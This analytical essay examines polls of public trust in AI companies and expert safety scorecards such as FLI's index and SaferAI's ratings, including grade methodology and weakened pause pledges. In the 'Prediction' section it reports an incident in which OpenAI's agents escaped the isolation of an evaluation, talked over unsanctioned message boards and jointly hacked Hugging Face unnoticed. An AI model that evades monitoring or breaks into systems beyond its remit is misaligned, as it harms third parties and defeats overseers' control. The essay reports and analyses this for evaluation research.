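ChatGPT's results abroad are also hard to reconcile with a general reaction to scandal. Its net trust fell slightly in the United States over the year, but rose by 4.6 points in Britain, 4.7 in France and almost 10 in India. People in those countries may have seen less coverage of the lawsuit, so these results are only weak evidence that the lawsuit did not reduce trust.

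### Why no single controversy can take the blame

Few surveys on trust ran close enough to the events to measure their effect. Pew's two readings are 18 months apart, and an annual survey can't separate the effect of July's news from that of August's. The pollster Civiqs tracked American opinion daily from April to August 2025, a nearly ideal design for testing the effects of the Grok and Meta controversies. However, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) gives only the percentages as of 27 August, the day after the parents sued OpenAI. Two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe by then, but the report doesn't show whether that share had risen over the summer.

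Many people also had no opinion of the companies for the controversies to change. In June 2026, almost a year after Grok's antisemitic posts, only 51% of adults in Verasight's survey had heard of Grok. In Morning Consult's spring figures, 80% had no opinion of xAI and 44% had no opinion of OpenAI. In its *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked people in an open question whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, and most didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

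The minority with opinions seem to notice how companies behave. xAI and Palantir drew the most negative comments in the Slingshot poll, and several people praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses. But about three-quarters of Americans have no view of Anthropic, so even an episode that impressed everyone who followed it would barely change a national average.

Trust was also low to begin with, which limits how far it can fall. In August 2024, 32% of adults had at least some confidence in companies. Suppose that half of them heard about a scandal, and that it destroyed the confidence of one in ten of those who did. The national figure would fall by

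0.32 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1.6 points

If the scandal changed one mind in ten, Pew's two surveys would probably miss it. They would have a good chance of detecting the change only if it were twice as large, at one in five. People who already distrusted the companies may have become angrier or more certain, but those who answered "none" in 2024 could not choose a lower answer in 2026.

None of the repeated questions above mentions a particular controversy. To measure the effect of the leaked Meta rules, for example, a pollster could describe them to a random half of the respondents and then ask everyone how much they trust Meta. The difference between the two halves would show how much the information can affect people who hear it. This would be better than asking people whether the rules had made them trust Meta less, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and those who already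 disliked Meta would tend to say yes. To estimate the real effect on the public, the pollster would also need to know how many people had heard about the rules.

### After OpenAI's incident in July 2026

On 22 July 2026, Rowe (2026) reported in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. This story was much more relevant to severe risk than most of the earlier controversies. Pollsters happened to have collected some new data just before it.

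The Annenberg Public Policy Center had finished its second survey on 19 July. Between February and July, the share of respondents who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, within the margin of error. A third survey of the same people could show whether the incident changed their views on regulation, although the centre does not ask about trust in AI companies.

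Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey that ran from 5 July to 1 August, so some people answered before the news and some after it. Researchers can compare the two groups as a rough experiment. They would have to check that the groups were otherwise alike, because people who answer online surveys quickly often differ in age or interest from those who take weeks. The survey covers trust in the technology, so the comparison would only indirectly test trust in OpenAI.

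Polls from the autumn suggest that general attitudes to the pace of AI had not changed much. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In February, Pew had found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two questions were worded similarly but not identically, so this comparison could miss a change of a few points in either direction.

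ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), also from October, found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many job losses and 33% for human extinction. Without a June figure for the same question, it is unclear whether OpenAI's incident raised concern about hacking.

By October, other news could also have affected respondents' answers. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and on 29 September he met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Quinnipiac's September question about the leaders of AI companies can't isolate the incident's effect either, because Pew's February question is too different to serve as a baseline.

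The most useful evidence would be Morning Consult's monthly brand figures for June to September 2026. If OpenAI's net trust fell in August while Google's and Anthropic's held steady, the incident would be the most likely cause. If all three fell together, the incident or something else might have damaged trust in the whole industry. Pew could add a slower check by repeating its company question, ideally naming OpenAI in the version given to half the sample.

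## How expert ratings moved after the same controversies

Public trust in AI companies hardly moved overall, but the companies' safety grades changed considerably, mostly upwards. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (December 2024) gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. A year later, after the scandals over Grok, Meta's chatbot rules and the ChatGPT lawsuit, OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Meta to a D.

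A higher grade doesn't always mean that a company has become more careful. Five things can change a grade between editions:

1. Conduct: the company does more or less for safety. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic started training its models on users' conversations by default, which helped to lower its Current Harms grade from a B- to a C+.
2. Disclosure: the company reveals more or less about what it does.
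3. Indicators: FLI adds, drops or moves the items that reviewers consider.
4. Judges: new reviewers join, or the old ones become stricter or more lenient.
5. The cut-off between letters: a tiny change in the score carries the company across a boundary.

### Grades in four editions

The table gives each company's overall grade, with its score in brackets. Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

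| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
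| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

FLI changed the indicators, the panel and the list of companies every time. Only four reviewers (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj) served on all four panels.

The index has no baseline for the earliest controversies because FLI began collecting evidence in May 2024, six months after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Google's delayed model card came between the first and second editions, and the scandals of July and August 2025 came between the second and third.

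### Why most grades rose in July 2025

OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 between the first two editions, more than any other company's. Nearly half of the rise came from the domain now called Information Sharing, where its score went from 0.88 to 3.00.

OpenAI's participation in FLI's survey is one possible reason for its gain. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024, so FLI lowered its score in this domain by one "grade step", but it answered in 2025. Even if a grade step was a full letter, avoiding the penalty would have added only 0.17 points to the overall score (1.0 ÷ 6). Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gained about two points each in the domain without answering the 2025 survey.

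Much of the apparent gain in openness probably came about because the Future of Life Institute had rebuilt the domain. In 2024 the domain included lobbying, and reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety laws. For the July 2025 edition, the institute's staff moved lobbying to the governance domain and brought in other indicators, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts.

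Some of the rise did reflect what companies had done. Meta and xAI had no published safety framework at the time of the first edition, but by the second Meta had one and xAI had a draft. Both companies' scores in that domain rose from 0.35 to 1.50, which accounts for a little under half of each company's overall rise.

One of OpenAI's controversies may have helped its grade. The company published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists exposed agreements that restricted former staff from criticizing it. No other company in the index had published such a policy, and FLI listed its publication first among the reasons for OpenAI's second place. Reviewers held the old agreements against OpenAI, but its governance score still rose slightly.

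The experts were harsher about OpenAI's loss of safety researchers and its failure to keep promises to the team that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had led. OpenAI's Existential Safety grade fell from a D- to an F. Its score in that domain was already only 0.93, so the fall to 0.67 lowered its overall score by just 0.04 points.

### When an indicator moves

In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, lobbying moved again, from governance to Information Sharing. The governance scores then changed in a revealing pattern:

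| Company | Reviewers' view of its lobbying, July 2025 | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favourable | 3.70 | 2.82 | −0.88 |
| xAI | Favourable | 1.85 | 1.20 | −0.65 |
| OpenAI | Unfavourable | 1.70 | 2.54 | +0.84 |
| Google DeepMind | Unfavourable | 1.00 | 1.80 | +0.80 |
| Meta | Unfavourable | 0.85 | 1.28 | +0.43 |

When lobbying was removed from the domain, scores fell for both companies with a favourable lobbying record and rose for all three with an unfavourable one. If reviewers had given OpenAI an F for lobbying in July and counted it as a third of the domain, removing it would have raised OpenAI's score from 1.70 to 2.55, which almost exactly matches the actual increase.

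Moving the lobbying indicator can't easily explain all of Anthropic's drop from an A- to a B-. Even if Anthropic had earned an A+ for lobbying, that indicator would have had to make up about 60% of the domain to account for the whole drop. But Anthropic had meanwhile told FLI more about its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it, so there is little sign that its governance had got worse. Reporting the lower grade as a decline in governance would probably have been wrong.

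OpenAI's rating also rose because it had finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation, with its non-profit arm keeping significant control. One reviewer called the result "far better than expected".

### When the judges change

The six Risk Assessment indicators stayed essentially the same in the last three editions, so the scores in that domain give some idea of how much ratings depend on the judges. All seven returning companies scored higher in December 2025 than in July 2025, by an average of 0.84 points. By July 2026, six of the eight companies from the December edition had a lower letter grade.

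Some companies had changed what they did or disclosed. For instance, xAI and Z.ai shared more about their testing in late 2025. But Anthropic's rating rose from 2.50 to 3.18 even though it no longer had a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The July panel had praised Anthropic as the only company to run one.

DeepSeek's Risk Assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00 between the two 2025 editions, even though FLI assessed the same model, R1, in both. In December, FLI was still telling the company to publish system cards and basic evaluations. By then, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng had joined the panel, and FLI had given reviewers a fuller explanation of Chinese regulation. Either change could have made the panel more lenient towards DeepSeek.

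Neither explains why its grade fell back to an F in July 2026, when both reviewers and the explanation remained. Perhaps reviewers expected more as models became more capable. FLI defines its scale in absolute terms, but testing that counts as "serious" for a weak model may look inadequate for one that can break into computer systems.

FLI could measure this effect by asking each new panel to regrade a few companies from an old edition's evidence, without seeing the old grades. If the new grades were lower, FLI would know roughly how much stricter the new panel was.

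### What the scandals cost

FLI had no indicator for safety incidents until July 2026, so reviewers had no obvious place to count a scandal, but some evidently did so anyway. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI's Current Harms score fell by 1.23 points, and reviewers urged the company to do more to prevent suicides and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims".

FLI had replaced two of the security tests in that domain, which may have lowered other companies' scores too. Anthropic lost 0.37 points and Google DeepMind lost 0.40. Relative to them, OpenAI lost about 0.85 points, which lowered its overall score by 0.14. Gains in four other domains added 0.42 to its overall score, so its overall grade rose in the months when it faced its first wrongful-death suit.

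xAI's Current Harms score fell by 0.93, but FLI attributed its poor result mainly to a safety benchmark, not to Grok's antisemitic posts. Meta's score fell by 0.32, less than Anthropic's, so the leaked chatbot rules seem to have cost it nothing.

After FLI added the incident indicator, Meta's grade in the domain dropped from D+ to D-. But Meta had answered the survey for the first time, and its Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+ and its overall grade also went up.

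xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 in the same edition. Grok's sexualised images can account for only a small part of this, because xAI's Current Harms score was already down to 0.57. Losing all of it would have taken less than 0.1 off the overall score. Larger losses came from Information Sharing, where xAI went from a C to a D after failing to return the survey for the first time.

### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

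In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard, a downward arrow marks OpenAI's change from a C+ to a C. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the 2.30 boundary for a C+.

A fall of 0.03 is less than 1% of the scale. On a panel of four, one reviewer could have caused it by lowering a grade in one domain from a B to a C+.

Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but it kept its C because no boundary was in the way.

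OpenAI's domain grades fell in Risk Assessment, Governance and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. Its Risk Assessment grade dropped from a B to a C+, but FLI named it the new leader in that domain because Anthropic's score had fallen further.

### SaferAI's two sets of ratings

SaferAI rated the companies' risk management in October 2024 and again in July 2025. In the second round, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The paper that SaferAI's researchers later published gives slightly different figures for some companies. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores both fell between the two rounds, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place.

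SaferAI originally scored companies out of five, and converting those scores to percentages doesn't distort them. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's 2024 result as 14%, which equals 0.7 out of five. But the earlier and later ratings can't be compared fairly, because SaferAI narrowed its scope between them from all of a company's public documents to its safety framework.

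That change probably explains much of the fall for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both publish a lot of safety research, which could help their ratings in 2024 but not in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework was also vague about who makes decisions, and it scored only 11% for governance in SaferAI's later paper.

The longer interval between Anthropic's tests can't have contributed, because SaferAI still gave the company full marks for testing frequency. SaferAI would have to score the 2024 versions of the two frameworks against the 2025 criteria to find out whether they had really become weaker.

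Meta's rise is easier to believe because it had no framework in October 2024, and publishing its first one is the kind of improvement SaferAI measures. But the scores cover only what companies have written, so the rise doesn't show that Meta followed its framework, even though Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains a score of 100% as measures "implemented in an exemplary fashion".

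### The weakened pause pledges

Several companies once promised to pause if their models approached a specified level of danger and their safeguards were not ready. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers found that four of them had weakened or abandoned these pledges:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. It made the change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
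- OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, in one reviewer's judgment.
- Meta also retreated from its commitments, according to the same reviewer.

The reason given in these revisions is that if one company stops while its competitors continue, the danger arrives anyway, and the company most concerned about it loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing with others, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. FLI objects that these offers depend on many companies in several countries stopping at once, and don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

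The argument from competition is partly convincing, but the companies already had rivals when they made the pledges, so they could have foreseen the problem. The reviewers shared SaferAI's worry that each company could use another's carelessness as an excuse, and one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades for safety frameworks give little hint of this:

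| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.62) | C- |

Anthropic's and Meta's scores rose in the same domain in which reviewers had criticized them. Anthropic's rise may have been as small as 0.05 points, but its score did not fall. Reviewers gave it credit for detailed thresholds, a senior officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. These merits evidently made up for the lost pledge.

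Anthropic's overall grade was even less likely to change. Suppose that the pause pledge counted for a quarter of the Safety Frameworks domain, and that Anthropic went from an A to an F on it. The overall score would fall by

4.0 ÷ 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17

Anthropic's score was 0.36 points above the boundary for a C. To push it below that boundary through this domain alone, reviewers would have had to give Anthropic's framework a D- or an F. That would have made little sense, since they considered it the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks.

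An average can therefore reflect the loss of one commitment only as one missing item among many. But a company that drops one pledge because it has become too burdensome also gives readers reason to doubt that it would keep others, such as its pledge on outside audits, if they became burdensome too. Reviewers could lower every grade that depends on the company's word, but FLI asks them to judge its current practices against a fixed standard, and Anthropic's other commitments were as good on paper as before.

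FLI could rule that a company which withdraws a major safety commitment can't get a higher rating in that domain for a year. Driving examiners do something similar when they fail a candidate for one dangerous mistake, however good the rest of the drive. But the rule would give companies a reason not to promise anything. Mistral, for example, couldn't be penalized for withdrawing a pause pledge from a framework, because it has never published one.

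It would be safer to leave the grade unchanged and list withdrawn commitments beside it, with the old and new wording and the company's reason for each change. Journalists can already report the two separately, as Axios did when it put the retreat from safety pledges in its headline and Anthropic's C+ further down.

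## Whether these instruments capture moral standing

A company could do well in polls and on scorecards and still lack moral standing, if people happily use its products but don't accept that it speaks about safety in good faith. To help judge how well the existing instruments capture moral standing, researchers can ask whether the instruments cover every part of it, whether their results agree, whether they measure more than general attitudes to business and government, and whether they predict how companies behave.

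### Coverage

The table sets out the nearest that anyone has come to measuring each of the five parts of moral standing.

| Part | Polls | Expert surveys, statements and testimony | Scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Confidence that companies can control their models | Staff accounts of safety plans | Test results, outside testing, incident records |
| Sincerity | Opinions about AI companies as a group | Individual insiders' impressions | Whether leaders speak publicly about severe risks |
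| Independence from self-interest | Whether companies put profit before the public good | Staff accounts of choices between safety and competition | Legal structure |
| Agreement between word and deed | Trust in companies to keep their commitments | Accusations of broken promises | Audits of promises against public evidence |
| Accepted right to speak for others' safety | Trust in companies to make decisions about AI | Trust in companies to shape AI in the public interest | Nothing |

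These instruments cover sincerity least well. In May 2026, Morning Consult found that 13% of American adults agreed that AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". Agreement was low for all 16 positive statements in the survey, and the most popular, about making information easier to access, got 31%.

Most of the other 87% may have had no view. In the same survey, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither.

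The indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index that comes closest to measuring moral standing covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A cynical chief executive could score well by giving alarming speeches, and Mistral's leaders, whom reviewers found the most dismissive of such risks, may sincerely believe what they say.

FLI's reviewers compared some leaders' words with their companies' conduct. They saw a gap between the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Google's "largely uncooperative" approach to policy, and another between Elon Musk's personal support for a California safety bill and xAI's near-silence on most policy questions. But Hassabis may believe what he says and have little control over Google's lobbyists, so it isn't obvious whose beliefs count as the company's.

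Independence has a different problem, because graders mix it with other things. The reviewers credited Anthropic with keeping firm limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons even though this lost it a Pentagon contract. They also criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system in that case. The single B- for Current Harms therefore combines Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits, which is evidence that it will give up money for a principle, with Amodei's answer, which is evidence about how well the company can oversee its customers.

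Graders can reasonably leave sincerity out when outsiders can check a company's testing, because a cynical company that tests its models properly protects people just as well as a sincere one. When outsiders can't check the testing, the company's motives matter a great deal. A scorecard that omits sincerity may be a sound measure of safety practices, but people shouldn't read it as a measure of moral standing.

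### Agreement

If different judges rank the companies similarly, the ranking probably reflects something beyond a single judge's taste. FLI and SaferAI both published ratings in July 2025, and five companies appeared in both.

| Company | FLI's rank | SaferAI's rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
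| xAI | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. With *n* companies and differences in rank *d*, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.70

AI Lab Watch's ranking from the same month correlates at 0.80 with FLI's and 0.70 with SaferAI's.

These numbers come from only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 match FLI's order at least as closely as SaferAI's does, so a random order would have about a 12% chance of matching it that closely. All the agreement between FLI and SaferAI comes from the top two places. Among the other three companies, the correlation is −0.5.

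The judges were also not independent of one another. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the July 2025 edition of its index imported SaferAI's assessment into the Safety Frameworks domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. For the Existential Safety domain, FLI also used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research. In the 2026 edition, FLI's staff still drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but FLI's own reviewers did all the scoring.

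Without the borrowed domain, the July 2025 scores are roughly 2.7 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.2 for xAI and 1.0 for Meta. The order is the same, so FLI did not simply copy SaferAI's ranking.

The three graders still overlap in a subtler way, because they all worked mainly from what companies publish and care a lot about extreme risks. They could agree completely about that published material and still know little about how the companies behave.

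Investors have had a similar problem for decades with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99, partly because credit raters all estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default.

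To find out why the ESG agencies disagreed, Berg and his co-authors sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and worked out how each agency combined the categories into a rating. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Agencies assessed the same thing with different indicators, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases. AI graders do this too, which is how SaferAI and AI Lab Watch came to give Microsoft such different scores for security.
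- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency counted something, such as lobbying, that another ignored. FLI counts lobbying and SaferAI does not.
- Weight accounted for only 6%. Agencies differed over how much each category should matter.

If AI scorecards are like ESG ratings, arguing over weights will settle little, and graders would do better to agree on what counts as good evidence for each practice. This may be hardest for governance, where the average correlation between the ESG agencies' ratings was only 0.30.

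Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A firm that did well in one category tended to do well in others from the same agency, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains. It may be better at all five, or reviewers who already think of it as the careful company could be reading its documents more generously. FLI could test for this by removing company names from some of the evidence, though reviewers would often recognise the company anyway.

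Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores still contain useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They oppose making all agencies use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and companies would learn to manipulate it. For AI, too, several imperfect scorecards are probably better than one official one. But averaging them reduces error only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes, so FLI's borrowing makes averaging less effective even when it improves the evidence.

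### Raters and the public

Anthropic came first in every edition of FLI's index. Yet about three in four young Americans polled by CNBC and Generation Lab did not trust its chief executive on AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Across the heads of five companies, the correlation between the poll results and FLI's July 2026 ranking is −0.4.

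The contrast looks much weaker in Morning Consult's figures for March and April 2026, which separate distrust from having no opinion.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | 45% |

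The last column correlates with FLI's ranking at 0.70, the same as the correlation between SaferAI's and FLI's rankings the year before. Anthropic ranks second here but was last of the five in the CNBC poll. Some of the difference must come from the age groups and from asking about brands instead of executives, but treating unfamiliarity as distrust could easily account for much of it.

This doesn't mean the public has confirmed the experts' ranking. People with an opinion of Anthropic are a small and probably unusual group, and many may be thinking of how well its chatbot works.

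### Distinctness

People who say they distrust AI companies may be expressing a general distrust of big business, technology or the people in charge. If so, we would learn little from the polls about how the companies handle safety.

Morning Consult's May survey has evidence on both sides. AI companies had a net trust score of −14, between law enforcement (−16) and retailers (−11) and well above the federal government (−28). With 1,048 respondents, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, so AI companies appear to be trusted about as much as an ordinary large business and clearly more than the government.

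Its brand tracking is less favorable to AI companies. Of 198 types of brand, AI has the tenth-highest distrust among people who know the brands, at 25.5%, compared with 32.2% for tobacco and 25.4% for social media. AI companies are level with social media platforms on this measure but nine points ahead of them on the other, so whether AI companies are unusually distrusted depends on what people are asked to trust them with.

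Between 2024 and 2026, each party's confidence in companies moved in the same direction as its confidence in the government, so party loyalty, rather than views of the companies themselves, probably also explains much of the change.

To answer the question, researchers need each respondent's answers rather than averages, because two institutions can have the same average trust even if entirely different people trust each one. The answers need to cover AI companies, large companies in general, other technology companies and the government, all on the same scale and about a similar task. Researchers could then calculate how well a person's trust in the others predicts their trust in AI companies.

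They would have to allow for careless or wavering answers, which make two attitudes look more different than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two questions' reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose trust in AI companies correlates at 0.70 with trust in technology companies, and each question correlates at 0.75 with itself when the same people answer it again a week later. Correcting for this inconsistency gives a correlation of 0.70 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.93, so the two questions would be measuring nearly the same attitude. If the observed correlation were 0.45, the corrected one would be 0.60, and much of the variation in trust in AI companies could reflect opinions specific to them.

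If trust in AI companies is a distinct attitude, it should also respond to events specific to those companies. If a safety scandal at an AI company lowered trust in AI companies but not in banks or other technology firms, that would be better evidence of a distinct attitude than any correlation.

General distrust still matters, because a company that asks the public to accept its judgment about danger lacks that acceptance whether people doubt this company or all companies. People may also have good reason to expect a profit-seeking developer to behave like other profit-seeking firms. Knowing where the distrust comes from is mainly useful for working out what might change it. Better safety tests could win over someone who doubts OpenAI's testing, but probably not someone who thinks every large corporation lies.

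### Prediction

A useful rating should help people predict what a company will do next. On 7 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute named OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Within days, OpenAI had a serious failure in one of its own tests.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI meant to keep the AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation isolated from each other, but many of them found a way to communicate and jointly broke into Hugging Face over several days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

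It is tempting to conclude that FLI's grade was worthless. FLI has several good replies:

- A C+ is not a certificate of safety. OpenAI led a domain in which no company did well.
- The domain covers each company's flagship models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.
- FLI covers the monitoring of models in internal use under Existential Safety, where OpenAI got a D+.
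- The reviewers had already criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI, for doing too little about the risks of internal use.

So people who read FLI's comments would have been less surprised than those who saw only the letter grade. But the replies also show how little the Risk Assessment grade covers. Dangerous behaviour can occur before release, and a domain limited to flagship models leaves out some of a company's most capable systems.

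The incident also exposed a limit that no change to the indicators would fix. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so by then there was already a warning sign inside OpenAI that no outside grader could have known about, whether or not anyone at the company had noticed it.

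One incident can't show that OpenAI was worse at assessing risk than its rivals. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI may have been careless or unlucky, or it may have been running more of the experiments in which such incidents happen.

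A rough calculation shows how far one case should change someone's mind. Suppose that such an incident has a 10% chance of happening within six months at a company with good risk assessment and a 20% chance at a company with poor risk assessment. Someone who was 70% sure that OpenAI's was good should then revise that to

(0.70 × 0.10) ÷ (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 54%

That is a noticeable fall, but it doesn't reverse the original opinion. The result depends heavily on the 10% and 20%, which are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real figures.

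A proper test would count serious incidents at all nine companies over several editions and compare the counts with the companies' earlier grades. With only nine companies in a single edition, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to occur by chance. Researchers would also need to adjust for how many agents each company runs, since a company that hardly uses agents will have few incidents involving them.

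The biggest difficulty is that companies find and report many of the incidents themselves. A company that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds might record ten incidents while a careless rival records none. Good grades could then appear to predict bad behaviour. Predictive validity will be very hard to establish until outsiders can look for incidents in the same way at every company.

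### Better paperwork, same practice

Scorecards also change the behavior they measure, because companies know what the graders are looking for. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scorecard listed steps that could raise each company's future scores with "relatively modest effort". For four companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, one step was to publish a full whistleblowing policy.

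A policy is easier to produce than the behavior it describes. Lawyers can write one in a few weeks, whereas teaching managers to welcome bad news may take years and require the company to give up some launches. A company that wants a better grade will naturally start with the policy, and may stop there.

Three of the four indicators in FLI's Governance domain concern whistleblowing. Two of those cover whether the company's policy is public and how good it is, and only one covers how the company has treated people who spoke up. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, a company could go from an F to an A on both policy indicators, adding 2.0 points to its domain score and 0.33 to its overall score, without changing how it treats whistleblowers. The overall increase would be larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026.

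By then, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing its policy. The Future of Life Institute found that the better policies offered several ways to report a problem, including anonymous ones, but scored close to zero for standards of investigation and quality checks. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies.

This shows that good paperwork and poor practice can exist together, though it doesn't prove that any company was gaming the index. Berg and colleagues likewise argue that chief executives whose pay depends on an ESG rating might "hit the target" but "miss the point". FLI's reviewers also worry that independent audits, which a new Illinois law requires, could turn into box-ticking.

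Published policies can still change how companies behave. An engineer can show a manager the sentence in a policy that forbids retaliation. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call the same commitment impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Raters should keep rewarding good documents but grade them separately from conduct, so that readers can see when only the documents have improved.

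### A better instrument

A better instrument would combine a survey, an experiment, a graded scorecard and some checking inside the companies. It would report the parts of moral standing separately, because in an average, excellent engineering could make up for broken promises.

The survey would first ask whether respondents had heard of a named company, and then put five questions to those who had:

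| What it measures | Draft question |
|---|---|
| Ability | How confident are you that [company] can tell whether a new AI model is dangerous before releasing it? |
| Benevolence | If [company] could make more money by accepting a small extra risk to the public, how confident are you that it would refuse? |
| Integrity | If a rival dropped a safety promise, how confident are you that [company] would keep the same promise? |
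| Perceived sincerity | When the leaders of [company] warn about the dangers of AI, do they mostly mean it, mostly say it to help the company, or both equally? |
| Right to speak | When people decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, should [company] have the final say, a say alongside others, or no say? |

The first three questions would offer four levels of confidence, from "very" to "not at all", and all five would include "I don't know enough to say". To test whether the answers are specific to AI companies, researchers could ask the same people the first three questions about an aircraft maker and a drug company, changing only the product.

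Respondents may not separate the three qualities as clearly as researchers do. Someone who dislikes a company might answer "not at all" every time. If the answers on benevolence and integrity correlate above about 0.9 after correction, the pollster should combine them and report that the survey can't distinguish the two qualities.

An experiment could show which parts of a company's record people care about. Each respondent would read about an invented AI developer, with a computer choosing one version of each sentence at random:

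1. The company found a dangerous flaw in its latest model before release, or users found it afterwards.
2. When another product did badly in a safety test, the company delayed it and lost customers, or released it on time.
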